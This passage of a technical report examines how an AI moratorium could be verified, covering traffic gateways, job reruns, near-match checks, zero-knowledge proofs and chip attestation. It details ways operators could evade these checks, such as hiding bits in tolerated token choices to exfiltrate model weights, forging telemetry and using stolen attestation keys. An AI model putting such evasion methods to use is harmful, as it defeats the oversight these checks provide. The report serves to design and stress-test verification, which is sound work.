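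Storage seems affordable. For 100,000 chips each generating 2,000 tokens per second, they estimate that the prover would have to store 1,260 petabytes a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million. They put this below one percent of the data center's cost, even though they assume each token is sent in its own message with 200 bytes of packaging.

### Avoiding a chip that both sides must trust

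The verifier has no reason to trust a tap built by the prover, since it could skip some of the traffic. The prover has even less reason to trust the verifier's tap, because it reads users' conversations and could send them abroad. A chip that both sides trusted would solve the problem. Nuclear inspectors have long wanted one, but according to Cankaya's overview, thirty years of arms-control research have produced only extremely simple trusted circuits. A manufacturer can sabotage a chip in ways that are nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

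The gateway relies on optical splitters instead. The simplest kind is two glass fibers fused so that light entering one continues down both. A splitter has no circuits to sabotage, and both sides can inspect it. The verifier's processor computes the hashes, and a splitter on its outgoing cable gives the prover a copy of everything it sends. The prover computes the same hashes from its own data, so it would notice if the processor sent anything else.

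The processor could still send secrets by varying the timing of the hashes, so the hashes pass through a device of the prover's that releases them at controlled times. Another splitter lets the verifier check that this device did not change the hashes.

The gateway also has to stop the prover from hiding messages in the packets' headers, which contain arbitrary values such as connection numbers. It overwrites these values with random numbers that the prover and verifier generate together. Each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, then both reveal their numbers. The gateway combines them bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If the prover chose 1011 and the verifier 0110, the result is 1101. As long as one side chose at random, the other cannot control the result.

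The audit room in Cankaya's overview applies the same principle to larger computers. It contains at least three small clusters, including one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All the clusters receive the same data, and a verdict leaves the room only if their results match. A malicious machine could deliberately return a different result to signal one bit to the verifier, so the parties would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

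Nobody has yet built the complete gateway. Cankaya and colleagues simulated part of it in software at about 39 megabits per second, whereas their example data center would send out about 320 gigabits per second. Other engineers have built devices that clean packet headers at 100 gigabits per second, so speed is probably a smaller problem than security. The design fails if data can leave by any other route, such as a hidden radio or signals on the power lines. According to the overview, holding such leaks below a few kilobits per second is far more achievable than eliminating them.

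### How many jobs to rerun

Suppose the prover has submitted false records for *m* illicit jobs, and the verifier reruns each recorded job with probability *s*. The chance of missing any one illicit job is 1 − *s*, so the chance of missing all of them is:

(1 − *s*)^*m*

The table applies this to a sampling rate of one job in a thousand. The last column assumes reruns expose only half the illicit jobs they test, which has the same effect as halving the sampling rate.

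| Illicit jobs | Chance of missing all, if a rerun exposes every one | Chance of missing all, if it exposes half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 61% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 8% |

A prover can hide a few false records but not thousands. The number of records the verifier must rerun depends on how small a fraction of false records it wants to detect, not on the size of the data center. If 0.1 percent of records are false, 3,200 random samples have a 96 percent chance of including at least one, whether the prover keeps a million records or a trillion. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, calculates that rerunning 3,200 conversations of 6,000 tokens would take 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations for a model with 100 billion active parameters. One H100 would take about an hour to do this at the speed assumed for the draft treaty.

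These results depend on what counts as a job. The draft treaty's Strict Threshold of 10²⁴ operations is enough computing for more than two billion R1 conversations of that length. If an operator hid a run of that size behind two billion false conversation records, a verifier who reran one in 100 million would almost certainly find at least one false record. But if the operator recorded the run as a single long job, a verifier sampling 0.1 percent of jobs would miss it 999 times in 1,000. The verifier should therefore divide the work into units of equal computing and sample from those, however the operator divides it into jobs.

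### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

Rerunning a job is a simple test only if an honest rerun gives the same answer, and it often doesn't. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave a Qwen model the same prompt 1,000 times. The software always chose the most likely token, with no deliberate randomness, but the model produced 80 different answers.

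The cause is rounding. A chip that kept only three significant digits would calculate 1,000 + 4 as 1,000, and adding another 4 would leave it there. If it added the two fours first, it would get 1,008 and round it to 1,010. AI chips keep more digits, but they split long sums into parts that they add in parallel, and the split affects the result. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different token.

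The split depends partly on how many requests the chip is processing together, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines' conclusion that this changing load is the main reason answers vary. A user who repeats a prompt at a busier time may therefore get a different answer, although nothing random happened inside the chip.

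One remedy is to write software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the load. Cankaya says Thinking Machines' version reduces throughput by about 20 percent, so an operator would need about a quarter more chips to serve the same users. DeepSeek claims minimal overhead for the software behind its 2026 model, DeepSeek-V4. As part of this work, it replaced a common method that splits one user's text across several units of the chip. According to *DeepSeek V4 Infra* (jianyuh, 2026), DeepSeek wrote two separate programs for this calculation.

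Cankaya proposes leaving the software unchanged and recording what the verifier needs to reproduce the software's rounding: the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, how the operator divided the model among chips, and the batch size at each forward pass. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and it is a single number. With all five fixed, Cankaya's reruns matched to the last bit, even on different cards of the same type. The exceptions were some models compressed to integer weights, because parallel parts of the chip added to the same total in whatever order they finished.

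The verifier may not need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates how several Nvidia chips round numbers. For a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, it reproduced about 71 million intermediate values in one type of layer with no differences. The program does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models such as R1 or chips from other manufacturers. It also does not cover the backward pass, so it could not yet check declared training.

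Recording the batch size can also help reveal undeclared requests, because adding one to a batch may change the rounding in the results of the declared ones. Software like DeepSeek's removes this clue because it gives the same results for every batch size. The clue is also missing from some ordinary inference, since batch size stopped affecting prefill in Cankaya's tests once prompts exceeded about 4,000 tokens.

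Integer arithmetic would avoid rounding differences, because whole numbers give the same sum in any order. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic, and Verifiable Distributed Inference* (2026) presents software that gives identical results on ordinary processors and AI chips, but it compares its speed only with its own slowest version, so it is unclear how much it would slow a commercial service. Storing only some values as integers is not enough to make results repeatable. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports that numbers in 8-bit embeddings shifted by up to 0.03 when other inputs in the batch changed, because the software chose one scale for the whole batch.

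### Accepting near matches

If exact reruns are impractical, the verifier can check whether a difference is small enough to come from rounding. DiFR does this by reproducing the deliberate randomness in a chatbot's answers. The chatbot's software adds random noise to the model's score for each possible token and picks the token with the highest total. The noise is generated from a number called a seed, so a verifier who knows the seed can regenerate the same noise.

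Suppose the verifier calculates totals of 4.80 for "blue" and 4.79 for "grey", but the operator's recorded answer contains "grey". Rounding could explain a gap of 0.01, but a gap of 2 would be suspicious. DiFR averages these gaps over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds what honest machines produce. Because the verifier already has the whole answer, it can process all the tokens together as if they were a prompt, which is often three to five times faster than generating them again.

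Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. More than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly in honest reruns. They set a false-alarm rate of 1 percent and measured how much text the method needed to recognize several departures from the declared setup:

| Departure from the declaration | Text needed for reliable detection |
|---|---|
| Weights compressed to 4 bits, or the wrong seed | Usually 100–500 tokens |
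| KV cache compressed to 8 bits | Usually 1,000–5,000 tokens |
| Slightly more randomness than declared | A few thousand tokens on matching hardware, but not reliable for the largest model when honest runs came from different chips |

These departures are the kind a cloud provider might make to save money. A model that had received a little further training would be more relevant to a moratorium, but the main experiments did not include one. The small departures left more than 95 percent of tokens unchanged, so a lightly updated model might be hard to distinguish from the original by its text.

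A second version of DiFR compares compressed copies of the model's intermediate results and can detect 4-bit weights from as few as two tokens. But a match would show only that the declared model had processed the text, not that it had written it, because a prover could write the text by any method, run it through the declared model afterward and save the correct intermediate results.

### What tolerated mismatches can carry

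In the example above, the verifier would accept either "blue" or "grey". An operator could encode a bit in that choice, with "blue" for 0 and "grey" for 1. This is a covert channel, a way to send information out without the checks detecting it. Any rule that accepts more than one output creates such a channel, even if there is a good reason to accept them.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies how an attacker could smuggle a model's weights out of a data center inside ordinary answers. Cankaya and colleagues calculate from its results that, under seed-based checks, an operator could still hide about 0.1 bits per token, less than a two-hundredth of what an unchecked operator could hide. Across 200,000 chips generating 2,000 tokens per second each, that is 5 MB per second. At that rate, an operator who controlled every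 answer and kept the chips fully busy could send out R1's weights in about a day and a half.

The amount of data an operator could hide therefore depends on where the taps are. The gateway monitors traffic at the boundary of the whole data center, so the operator could hide pieces of a stolen or forbidden model in the answers from all 200,000 chips. Cankaya's overview suggests tapping each pod of a few hundred chips separately. At the same rate, a pod of 128 chips could hide only about 3.2 KB per second and would need more than six years to send out a model of R1's size. Sending one compressed update for a trillion-parameter model would take about three months, so pods could hardly train together this way.

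Exact reruns would close this channel, and the remaining ones are smaller. An operator could signal by cutting off answers at chosen points and blaming hardware failures, but Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this would carry only about a kilobit per day. The order of packets could carry much more unless the gateway fixes it. None of these measures limits messages hidden in incoming prompts, which users can word however they like.

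### Whose machines do the rerun

The audit needs the model's weights, the prompts and often the operator's own software. The verifier can rely on the result if it reruns the jobs on machines it trusts, but those machines handle the prover's most valuable secrets. Cankaya's overview proposes keeping them inside the prover's data center, cut off from other networks. They would have to be isolated more strictly than the monitored chips, since a leak of even a few bits could matter to the prover. The audit room would hold perhaps three server racks, so it would be easier to guard than a whole data center.

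If the prover's own chips do the rerun, no secrets have to move to foreign machines, but a chip could be rigged to return the recorded answer without redoing the calculation. The overview addresses this by separating the calculation from the comparison. A simple device that the verifier trusts gives a fast, untrusted chip the inputs but not the recorded result. The chip has to do the calculation to get the right answer, provided it cannot access the prover's archive. The simple device then compares the results, so the verifier does not have to trust an entire AI chip. The device still handles the inputs and results, so the prover has to make sure that it cannot send them out. Cryptographic proofs could avoid showing the data to any of the verifier's devices, but they are still very slow for large models.

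### What a match proves

An exact match is strong evidence about the sampled job. Cankaya suggests comparing a hash of the model's last internal result, which depends on nearly all the computation before it. A match shows that the declared weights and inputs produce the recorded output, and the verifier can check those weights against the list of permitted models. An operator could not pass off an updated model as the approved one if the update changed the result by even one bit.

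The match is much weaker evidence about the rest of the cluster. Cankaya and colleagues state that their gateway prevents the results of hidden work from leaving the cluster but does not directly prevent the work itself. An operator that trained on undeclared chips in the same cluster could pass every rerun, because the training need not produce any outgoing traffic. The operator could train on the prompts and answers already passing through the cluster, so it would not have to bring in data separately. The new model could stay on the premises until the state left the agreement, and then be used immediately. To find the model before then, the verifier would also need an estimate of the cluster's spare capacity.

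The overview also assumes that declared jobs can explain nearly everything on the cables, which Cankaya lists as an open question. Much of the traffic to an AI server is unrelated to prompts or answers, such as engineers' remote sessions, file transfers and the messages that coordinate the machines. Some of it contains details, such as chip temperatures, that no rerun can reproduce. An agreement would have to limit how much of this unexplained data may leave, since the operator could hide information in it too.

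## Proving that jobs are not training without revealing them

Reruns in an audit room require the operator to let at least some outside equipment handle its prompts, weights or results, and a state might refuse. The verifier would then have only hashes of the traffic and the software, so it could not check the code for a backward pass. Even reading the code would not always be enough, because an operator could make it deliberately confusing, and Rice's theorem shows that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it behaves in a given way. The verifier therefore needs a property that it can check from outside, and that inference has but frontier training lacks.

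### Small inputs, small outputs and limited computation

Reuter and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, propose such a property. A cluster's work is compartmentalized if the operator can divide all its traffic into pairs of an input and an output that respect three limits:

- The input has at most *I* bytes.
- The output has at most *O* bytes.
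- Computing the output from the input takes at most *C* operations.

The computation may also use the model weights and the inference code. The operator freezes these files beforehand by giving the verifier their hash. Nothing else may carry over from one pair to the next.

A chat service fits this description because its model does not change. Anyone with the model files and the conversation so far can reproduce the next reply, regardless of what the cluster did for other users. At two bytes per token, a million tokens of text take up only 2 MB.

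In training, each step depends on the one before. One of the paper's authors has illustrated the difference with Kimi K3, a large model from Moonshot AI. A single training step could process no more text than a long chat, but reproducing it also requires the training state left by the previous step, which the author puts at 10 to 20 TB. The frozen files do not contain that state, so it counts as input, and it is five to ten million times larger than the 2 MB. Treating the whole run as one pair would avoid the intermediate states, but a run on a trillion tokens, which is small by current standards, would need a million times as much text as the chat and far exceed the limit on computation.

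The limits do not depend on what the operator calls its data. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator could encode a model in harmless-looking inputs or outputs, and that a cluster could generate its own training data. A short program could therefore start an entire training run and return a one-line answer, which would satisfy both size limits and be excluded only by the limit on computation.

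A check could proceed as follows:

1. The operator gives the verifier the hash of its frozen files.
2. Taps around each pod record hashes of the traffic.
3. The operator divides the traffic into pairs and commits to the division.
4. The verifier picks some pairs at random.
5. For each one, the operator loads the frozen files onto a small, isolated computer with empty memory and enters the recorded input.
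6. A simple device compares the hash of the result with the recorded hash.

Inspectors would need to know how many chips the small computer has, how long it runs and how much data enters it, but not what it calculates. The operator could not load a list of ready-made answers, because it would have frozen the files before those answers existed. The agreement would also have to limit how often the operator may replace the frozen files, since a replacement could contain a new training state.

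If the verifier checks one pair in 1,000, the operator can expect to submit about 1,000 false pairs before the verifier catches one. At 2 MB each, those pairs could carry 2 GB of data. A single update for a model of R1's size would be about 18 GB, even with Covenant's compression.

### Training in small pieces

An operator could try to stay within the limits by splitting training into smaller jobs. Each job might start from the frozen weights and calculate gradients for a few pages of text. The input and the computation would be small, but the output would be a full set of gradients. With the same compression, that output would still be about 9,000 times larger than 2 MB.

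The operator could also divide the arithmetic. Two blocks of 1,000 by 1,000 eight-bit numbers occupy 2 MB, and multiplying them takes two billion operations. Training consists mostly of such multiplications, so the operator could store the training state outside the pods and present nearly every multiplication as a separate small pair. A run of 10²⁴ operations would need about 5 × 10¹⁴ pairs, with 10²¹ bytes of input. If 1,000 pods each received data at Lucid Computing's limit of 125 MB per second, the transfer would take about 250 years. An operator would look for a less wasteful division, but the example shows that total traffic must be limited as well as single pairs.

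Some training would pass. At DeepSeek's 13 bytes per parameter, 2 MB can hold the training state for about 150,000 parameters, and a 1 GB input limit, set to allow video, could leave room for 77 million. Both are far smaller than a frontier model. Training that stays inside one pod is a larger gap, because it produces no traffic to divide into pairs. As with traffic limits, the verifier would need smaller pods or a check on their memory.

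Long contexts are manageable as long as only text crosses the boundary. They require a higher limit on computation, because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. V3's training figures, scaled up, suggest that a million-token session would take roughly 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, about 30 times what the weights alone require. The Strict Threshold is still about 400,000 times higher. Letting the KV cache cross the boundary would be a bigger problem. For a million tokens it would take up 70 GB in R1, and a size limit that let it through would be only about 120 times smaller than V3's training state. The operator would therefore have to keep prefill and decode in the same pod, so that the cache stays inside.

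A successful check gives statistical evidence that the cluster could have produced nearly all its recorded traffic within the limits. Concluding that no frontier training took place requires a further argument. Reuter and colleagues argue that frontier training necessarily lacks the property and that a data center could not pass their checks during such a run, even with a training algorithm designed to evade them. That claim covers even algorithms nobody has invented yet, but the size of the gap makes it more plausible. An operator who shrank Kimi K3's training state a thousandfold would still exceed the input limit thousands of times over.

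### What a zero-knowledge proof shows

A zero-knowledge proof would let the operator show that a calculation was correct without giving the verifier's equipment any of the secret data. A common illustration uses a color-blind verifier with a red ball and a green ball that look identical to her. The prover claims that the colors differ but will not reveal which ball is red. The verifier hides the balls behind her back, swaps them or leaves them as they were, then shows them again and asks the prover whether she swapped them. A prover who sees the colors can always answer correctly, but one who is bluffing has to guess and would get through 20 rounds only about once in a million attempts. The verifier becomes convinced that the colors differ without learning which ball is red.

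Proofs about computer programs have a similar purpose. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) writes the general claim as "there exists *w* such that *D*(*x*, *w*) = 1", where *x* is public, *w* is secret, and *D* is a public program that returns 1 if its checks pass. On a monitored cluster, *x* would be the hashes of the traffic and the frozen files, and *w* would be the prompt, the reply and the weights. *D* would check that *w* matches the hashes and that the model produces this reply from this prompt. If the weights' hash is on a list of permitted models, the verifier learns that a permitted model could have written the reply, without seeing the model or the reply. For a secret model that is not on a list, *D* could check the limits on compartmentalized work instead.

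The proof would not show which chip did the work. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) states that such a proof shows only that the provider has a valid record of the calculation. As with reruns, the verifier would still have to account for the cluster's remaining capacity.

Checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. To check that two matrices *A* and *B* multiply to *C*, the verifier can pick a random vector *r* and compare *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. If *C* is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. For matrices with 7,000 rows and columns, this check takes about 2,000 times fewer operations than the multiplication.

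This shortcut fails because rounding makes the two results differ slightly even when the operator is honest. Most proof systems therefore convert the model to whole numbers and prove that version's computation, although the chips ran the original. Song points out that the two versions diverge in long texts and where two tokens are almost equally likely, so an honest operator may be unable to produce a proof. If the verifier accepts either token, the operator gains a covert channel. An author on an online forum tested several small models and found that this channel could typically carry about 0.3 bits per token.

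### The cost of a proof, and how sampling changes it

*Verde* (2025) estimated that proving a calculation took at least 10,000 times as much work as doing it. Specialized systems have since become much faster. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports slowdowns of about 10 to 1,000 times for the published systems that give a comparison, and a measured slowdown of 249 to 341 times for one layer of a model. According to Song, FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long to prove a calculation as an ordinary service takes to read the prompt.

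According to *Sable* (2026), FlashProve takes 0.56 trillionths of a second per active parameter per token on an H100. At that speed, a proof for R1 would take about 21 milliseconds per token, or three and a half minutes for a 10,000-token conversation. But FlashProve's result is for contexts of 1,024 tokens, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists long contexts among the cases where proofs still take a lot of computation.

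The forum author measured a much larger overhead. Proving that a committed model had produced one token took over a million times as long as the original forward pass. The test used tiny models, for which fixed overhead matters more, and proved the chip's exact rounding. Proving a whole-number version was about ten times faster.

The same author suggested that even a millionfold overhead might be practical, because the verifier can choose a few tokens at random after the cluster has produced them. If the operator reserves 0.1 percent of its computing for proofs, it can prove one token in a billion. It could then falsify about a billion tokens before it should expect to be caught. At two bytes per token, that would let it smuggle out 2 GB over the whole life of the agreement.

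In reply to this suggestion, a commenter objected that the proof has to cover every token in the context, not only the new one, which would take 10,000 times as much computation for an average context of 10,000 tokens. The forum author answered that the operator could commit to the KV cache as it grows and then prove a single decoding step. But the operator could then use a false step to alter the new cache entries as well as the token. The author estimated that these entries take up 30 KB for Kimi K3, so each false step could carry about 15,000 times as much hidden data as altering the token alone.

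The table compares these cases. The last row is a further calculation, which assumes that replies are 1,000 tokens long and that overhead stays similar to FlashProve's in long conversations.

| What the operator proves | Overhead | Share proved with 0.1% of computing | Data it could hide before expecting detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token, ignoring the cost of its context | 1 million | 1 token in 10⁹ | 2 GB |
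| One token with its 10,000-token context | 10 billion | 1 token in 10¹³ | 20 TB |
| One decoding step from a committed cache | 1 million | 1 step in 10⁹ | 30 TB |
| One whole conversation | 100 | 1 conversation in 100,000 | 200 MB |

The forum author considered tens of terabytes tolerable, but 30 TB could carry about 1,600 compressed updates for a model of R1's size, enough for a few pods to train together for some time. At an overhead of 100, the operator could not send even one such update. Whether proofs can protect a moratorium therefore depends largely on their overhead for long conversations.

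What a system proves matters as much as how fast it proves it. Song's own design keeps the chips' ordinary rounding and proves only random samples of each reply's calculation. It took 450 seconds to produce a proof for a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, and a verifier could check a proof of this kind in about 10 milliseconds. But its default settings would accept a reply in which just under half of the tokens broke the rules. Song chose these settings to detect providers who substitute a cheaper model, and a verifier worried about covert channels would need much stricter ones. Lowering the tolerance from 50 to 10 percent would make proofs take about 6.6 times as much computation.

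Cankaya prefers reruns in an isolated room and treats zero-knowledge proofs as a tentative "plan B" if they mature. The proofs would also need careful auditing, because errors in earlier proof systems have let provers prove false statements.

### Proofs about permitted training

An agreement may also allow some training, as the draft treaty does between its Monitored and Strict Thresholds. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose a way to prove, without revealing the model's design, that a permitted training run followed its declared plan.

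Before training, the developer commits to the architecture, data and starting weights. During the run, its chips hash selected intermediate results, while taps hash the traffic between machines. The verifier later picks a training step and some entries in that step's matrices. The developer reruns the step and proves that the chosen entries match the hashes and follow from the declared calculation, including the chips' actual rounding. The proofs also cover a running total of operations, which would show whether the run stayed below its limit.

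A random sample of 4,605 entries has about a 10⁻²⁰ chance of missing an error that affects at least one percent of all entries. If the error affects only one entry out of 10,000, that chance rises to 63 percent.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the method would add roughly 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training, mostly to make the chips' results repeatable. They contrast this with an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proofs would raise costs by a factor of about 500,000. The 2 to 10 percent covers the extra work during training but not the cost of producing the proofs, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect the proofs to cost a fraction of a percent of the training budget, because they would cover only samples.

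Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also estimate that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away, in mid-2029, if there is coordinated progress on 13 open problems. The design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models such as V3, reinforcement learning, training across several data centers, or traffic between chips in the same machine. They consider the proof of the backward pass the riskiest part, because nobody has demonstrated one in zero knowledge for a model with even a million parameters. If it meets a fundamental obstacle, they expect to have to rethink the protocol. An earlier system, VeriLoRA, did prove backward passes in models of up to 13 billion parameters, but only for adapter training and with whole-number arithmetic. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) has since reported proving times of 16 to 131 seconds for 512 tokens on models of up to 13 billion parameters, but its detailed timings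 cover only forward-pass operations.

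## Having the hardware attest to its workload or restrict it

Zero-knowledge proofs let a verifier check a computation without trusting the chip that performed it, but they take a lot of extra computing. A verifier willing to trust some of the hardware has options that take less computing. The chip can sign a statement about the software loaded on it (attestation), or its designers can make it bad at training.

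### How a chip attests to its software

The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key that is meant never to leave it, and signs a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but only the chip can produce one. A typical check has five steps:

1. When the chip starts, a small program built permanently into it hashes the first piece of firmware before running it. That firmware hashes the next piece of software, and so on.
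2. A protected register combines the hashes. Its new value is always the hash of the old value and the latest component's hash together, so software that starts later cannot erase the record of what started earlier.
3. The verifier sends the chip a fresh random number.
4. The chip signs the register's value together with the random number.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the certificate, confirms the random number, and compares the value with the one that approved software would produce.

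The random number stops an operator from sending an old report.

This measured startup records what ran but does not block anything. Many chips also have secure boot, which refuses to run firmware that the manufacturer has not signed. Consumer devices use similar protections. For example, hardware mechanisms on the iPhone stop users from installing unauthorized applications, according to the think tank CNAS (2024).

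Attestation is often combined with a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that isolates a program's code and data from the rest of the machine. The machine's owner can stop the program but is not supposed to be able to read its data or alter its code. Cloud companies sell this as confidential computing to customers who want to hide their data from the provider. Under a moratorium, the environment would have to protect the verifier's checks from the data center's operator.

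Nvidia has offered confidential computing on its AI chips since the H100. The chip's attestation report covers its identity, firmware and settings, and the driver that connects it to the host computer. It does not identify the model or the program running the model. That program starts on the host's main processor, so a separate report from that processor has to cover it.

A valid report also does not show where the chip is. An operator could forward the verifier's random number to a compliant chip in another building and return that chip's answer. Inspectors would therefore have to record which key belongs to which chip and then keep track of the chips.

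### Deciding whether the identified code trains

An attested hash identifies the code the chip loaded, but somebody still has to work out whether that code trains a model. PyTorch, a widely used software package for AI, can run a model or train one, depending on a short script. If the hash covers only PyTorch, it will be the same in both cases.

The verifier could keep a list of approved serving programs instead. Inspectors would read each program, confirm that it contains no way to update weights and cannot load further code, and add its hash to the list. Attestation would then show that a chip had loaded an approved program. But operators change their serving software often, and every update would need a new review. They may also refuse to show the code to a rival's inspectors.

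Baker and colleagues propose workload certificates, which would describe the job as well as the software. The prover would declare whether the job is training or inference, and which regions of memory hold the model and the data. Trusted system software, with access to the chip's memory and the small programs the chip runs, would then check the declaration.

The memory regions matter because inference only reads the weights, while training has to write new ones. If the prover declares one region as weights, the system software could check that nothing writes to it during inference. But a dishonest prover could keep a second model in a region declared as KV cache, which has to be writable. DeepSeek's decode unit, for example, has enough memory for a whole training state alongside the weights it serves. So the software would also have to determine what each program does with the cache.

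Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, because the prover may deliberately write confusing code. They still think on-chip checks could eventually leave smaller margins of error than any other method they consider, since the chip gives the most direct view of what it is running.

### Making telemetry hard to forge

The classifiers described earlier avoid the problem of reading code, but an operator who controls all the software can forge the readings they use. Rahman and Tajdari require three protections before a verifier relies on telemetry from such an operator:

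- **A protected source.** The monitoring program must get its readings by a route that the operator cannot alter, such as verified firmware. Otherwise, the operator's software could return invented numbers.
- **A signed channel.** The chip must sign the readings with a key held in its hardware, and include a fresh number from the verifier. Otherwise, the operator could train while sending readings recorded during an earlier day of inference.
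- **A verified monitor.** The verifier needs attestation for the monitoring program, including the classifier's own weights. Otherwise, the operator could install a classifier that labels everything as inference.

In this arrangement, attestation has to cover only the monitor, a small program that both sides can read in advance. The operator could change its serving software without asking for approval, but the verifier has to accept the classifier's errors.

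Signatures protect a reading only after the chip has taken it. If the operator can tamper with a power or temperature sensor, the chip will sign false readings. Telemetry from a state's own data center would therefore need physical protection too.

### A second processor in a sealed enclosure

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) puts the checks in a separate device called a guarantee processor, which would monitor how the AI chip is used and compare that use with agreed rules. The processor's design would be open to inspection, and a secure enclosure would surround both it and the chip.

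In their more robust version, the guarantee processor sits on the path data takes into and out of the AI chip, so the verifier does not have to trust what happens inside the chip. Modifying the network card may be enough to achieve this, and a company other than the chip's manufacturer could make that change.

Petrie and Aarne describe several kinds of checks, from keeping logs for later audits to examining jobs automatically. In one, the developer declares the job's compute graph, a map of its calculations and how the results of each feed into the next. An accurate graph of inference would contain no step that produces new weights. In their detailed example, the check counts the operations in a training run spread over many chips. A verifier would need that count under a treaty that allows small training runs.

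The guarantee processor could also control how the chips connect. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest encrypting the links between chips and limiting how many chips can join one group. This would enforce the pod boundaries described earlier without relying on separate network equipment. It would not prevent the training of a model whose training state fits inside one pod.

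The parties would need to update the rules as AI changes, but an update would take effect only if enough of the parties named in advance approved it. No single government or manufacturer could then loosen the rules or add a hidden surveillance function.

How strong the enclosure must be depends on the agreement's goal. To verify past behavior, it only has to be tamper-evident, so that nobody can open many devices without leaving traces. That is enough against a state that wants to appear compliant. A state ready to leave the agreement openly would not care about traces, so restraining it would require a tamper-responsive enclosure that permanently disables the chip before an attacker could bypass the checks.

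Under an agreement, disabling the chips would provide more warning time than leaving them intact. But it would also put a self-destruct mechanism inside equipment that hospitals and banks may depend on. A fault or a cyberattack could trigger the mechanism, so a state might refuse to install it. For enforcement tools in general, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any action.

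### Physical attacks and distrusted keys

Secure boot and trusted execution environments work best against attackers who can reach a machine only through its software. In 2025, academic researchers published several attacks that used inexpensive equipment connected to a server's memory. Battering RAM needed about $50 of parts and defeated protections from both Intel and AMD. TEE.fail cost less than $1,000 and extracted keys that sign attestation reports. With such keys, the researchers could make a job on an Nvidia chip appear to be running under confidential computing when it was not.

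Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist attacks that require physical access. A customer who trusts a cloud provider's guards may accept this, but it is a serious problem for a verifier, because a state that runs its own data center has unlimited access to the machines and far more than $1,000 to spend. An attacker can also use a key stolen from one machine to sign false reports about others.

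Better enclosures would make keys harder to steal, but verifiers would still have to trust the manufacturer. Whoever controls its master key can certify a key that is not in any real chip, then use that key to sign any report they like. If Nvidia helped an American operator, or the US government forced it to, a Chinese verifier could receive false reports with valid signatures about chips that were secretly training. The manufacturer also signs the firmware, so it could issue an update that changes what the chips report.

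China would worry instead that the security features in its own Nvidia chips could be used for spying or to switch the chips off. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips contain any. Two months earlier, American senators had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require security mechanisms in advanced AI chips before export, possibly including regular location checks, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Such a law would give other countries more reason to suspect the same hardware when it is offered for treaty verification.

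Chinese-made chips would reverse the problem, because American inspectors would have to trust keys issued by Chinese companies. O'Gara and colleagues note that a few companies, mostly in countries allied with the United States, dominate the supply of advanced chips. They see this as an advantage for governance, but it also means most of the world's AI chips would depend on keys controlled by one side.

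Baker and colleagues propose publishing the designs of the security features so that experts from both sides could examine them. The two sides would then have to confirm that the manufactured chips match the published design. One way would be to scan a chip's layout and compare it with the design files, which Baker and colleagues list as another unsolved problem.

### Chips that are bad at training

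Hardware restrictions could reduce the need for reports. If a chip can run models but is too slow to train them, the verifier only has to confirm what kind of chip it is.

Scher and Thiergart rate inference-only chips as moderately feasible within one to four years. Companies already sell chips specialized for inference, such as Groq's chips and Amazon's Inferentia, but specialization does not prevent training, and Scher and Thiergart cite a blog post about training on Inferentia. They think future chips would have to be deliberately designed to be inefficient at training, though some existing ones may already be unsuitable for training because they perform operations in a rigid order. A state could still invest heavily in working around such limits.

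A chip could be designed to hinder training by keeping its memory speed but reducing its arithmetic, since arithmetic limits training while memory speed limits decode with small batches. An H100 can perform about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and fetch 3.35 trillion bytes from memory, or roughly 600 operations per byte. Decode needs about two operations per byte for each user in a batch, if the model uses all its weights for every token and the KV cache is ignored, so arithmetic becomes the bottleneck only at about 300 users. A chip with the same memory speed but a tenth of the arithmetic could still serve about 30 users at full speed, while training would take roughly ten times as long.

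Designs made for export restrictions show a similar asymmetry. *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* reports that optimized designs improved decode by 27 percent over a restricted chip, but prefill by only 4 percent. Prefill is the main difficulty for this approach because, like training, it is limited by arithmetic. To read prompts, an operator would need either many more slow chips or a smaller number of unrestricted ones, which the verifier would have to watch closely.

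The market is already moving toward such a division of labor. Nvidia pairs its Vera Rubin systems with separate hardware, called LPX, for fast token generation. But some companies are adding training features to their own chips. The program of ISCA (2026), a computer-architecture conference, includes a paper whose title describes MTIA-3 as Meta's first training chip and mentions built-in network interfaces and engines for combining data from many chips. An inference-only chip could leave out these features, but that would probably slow training rather than prevent it.

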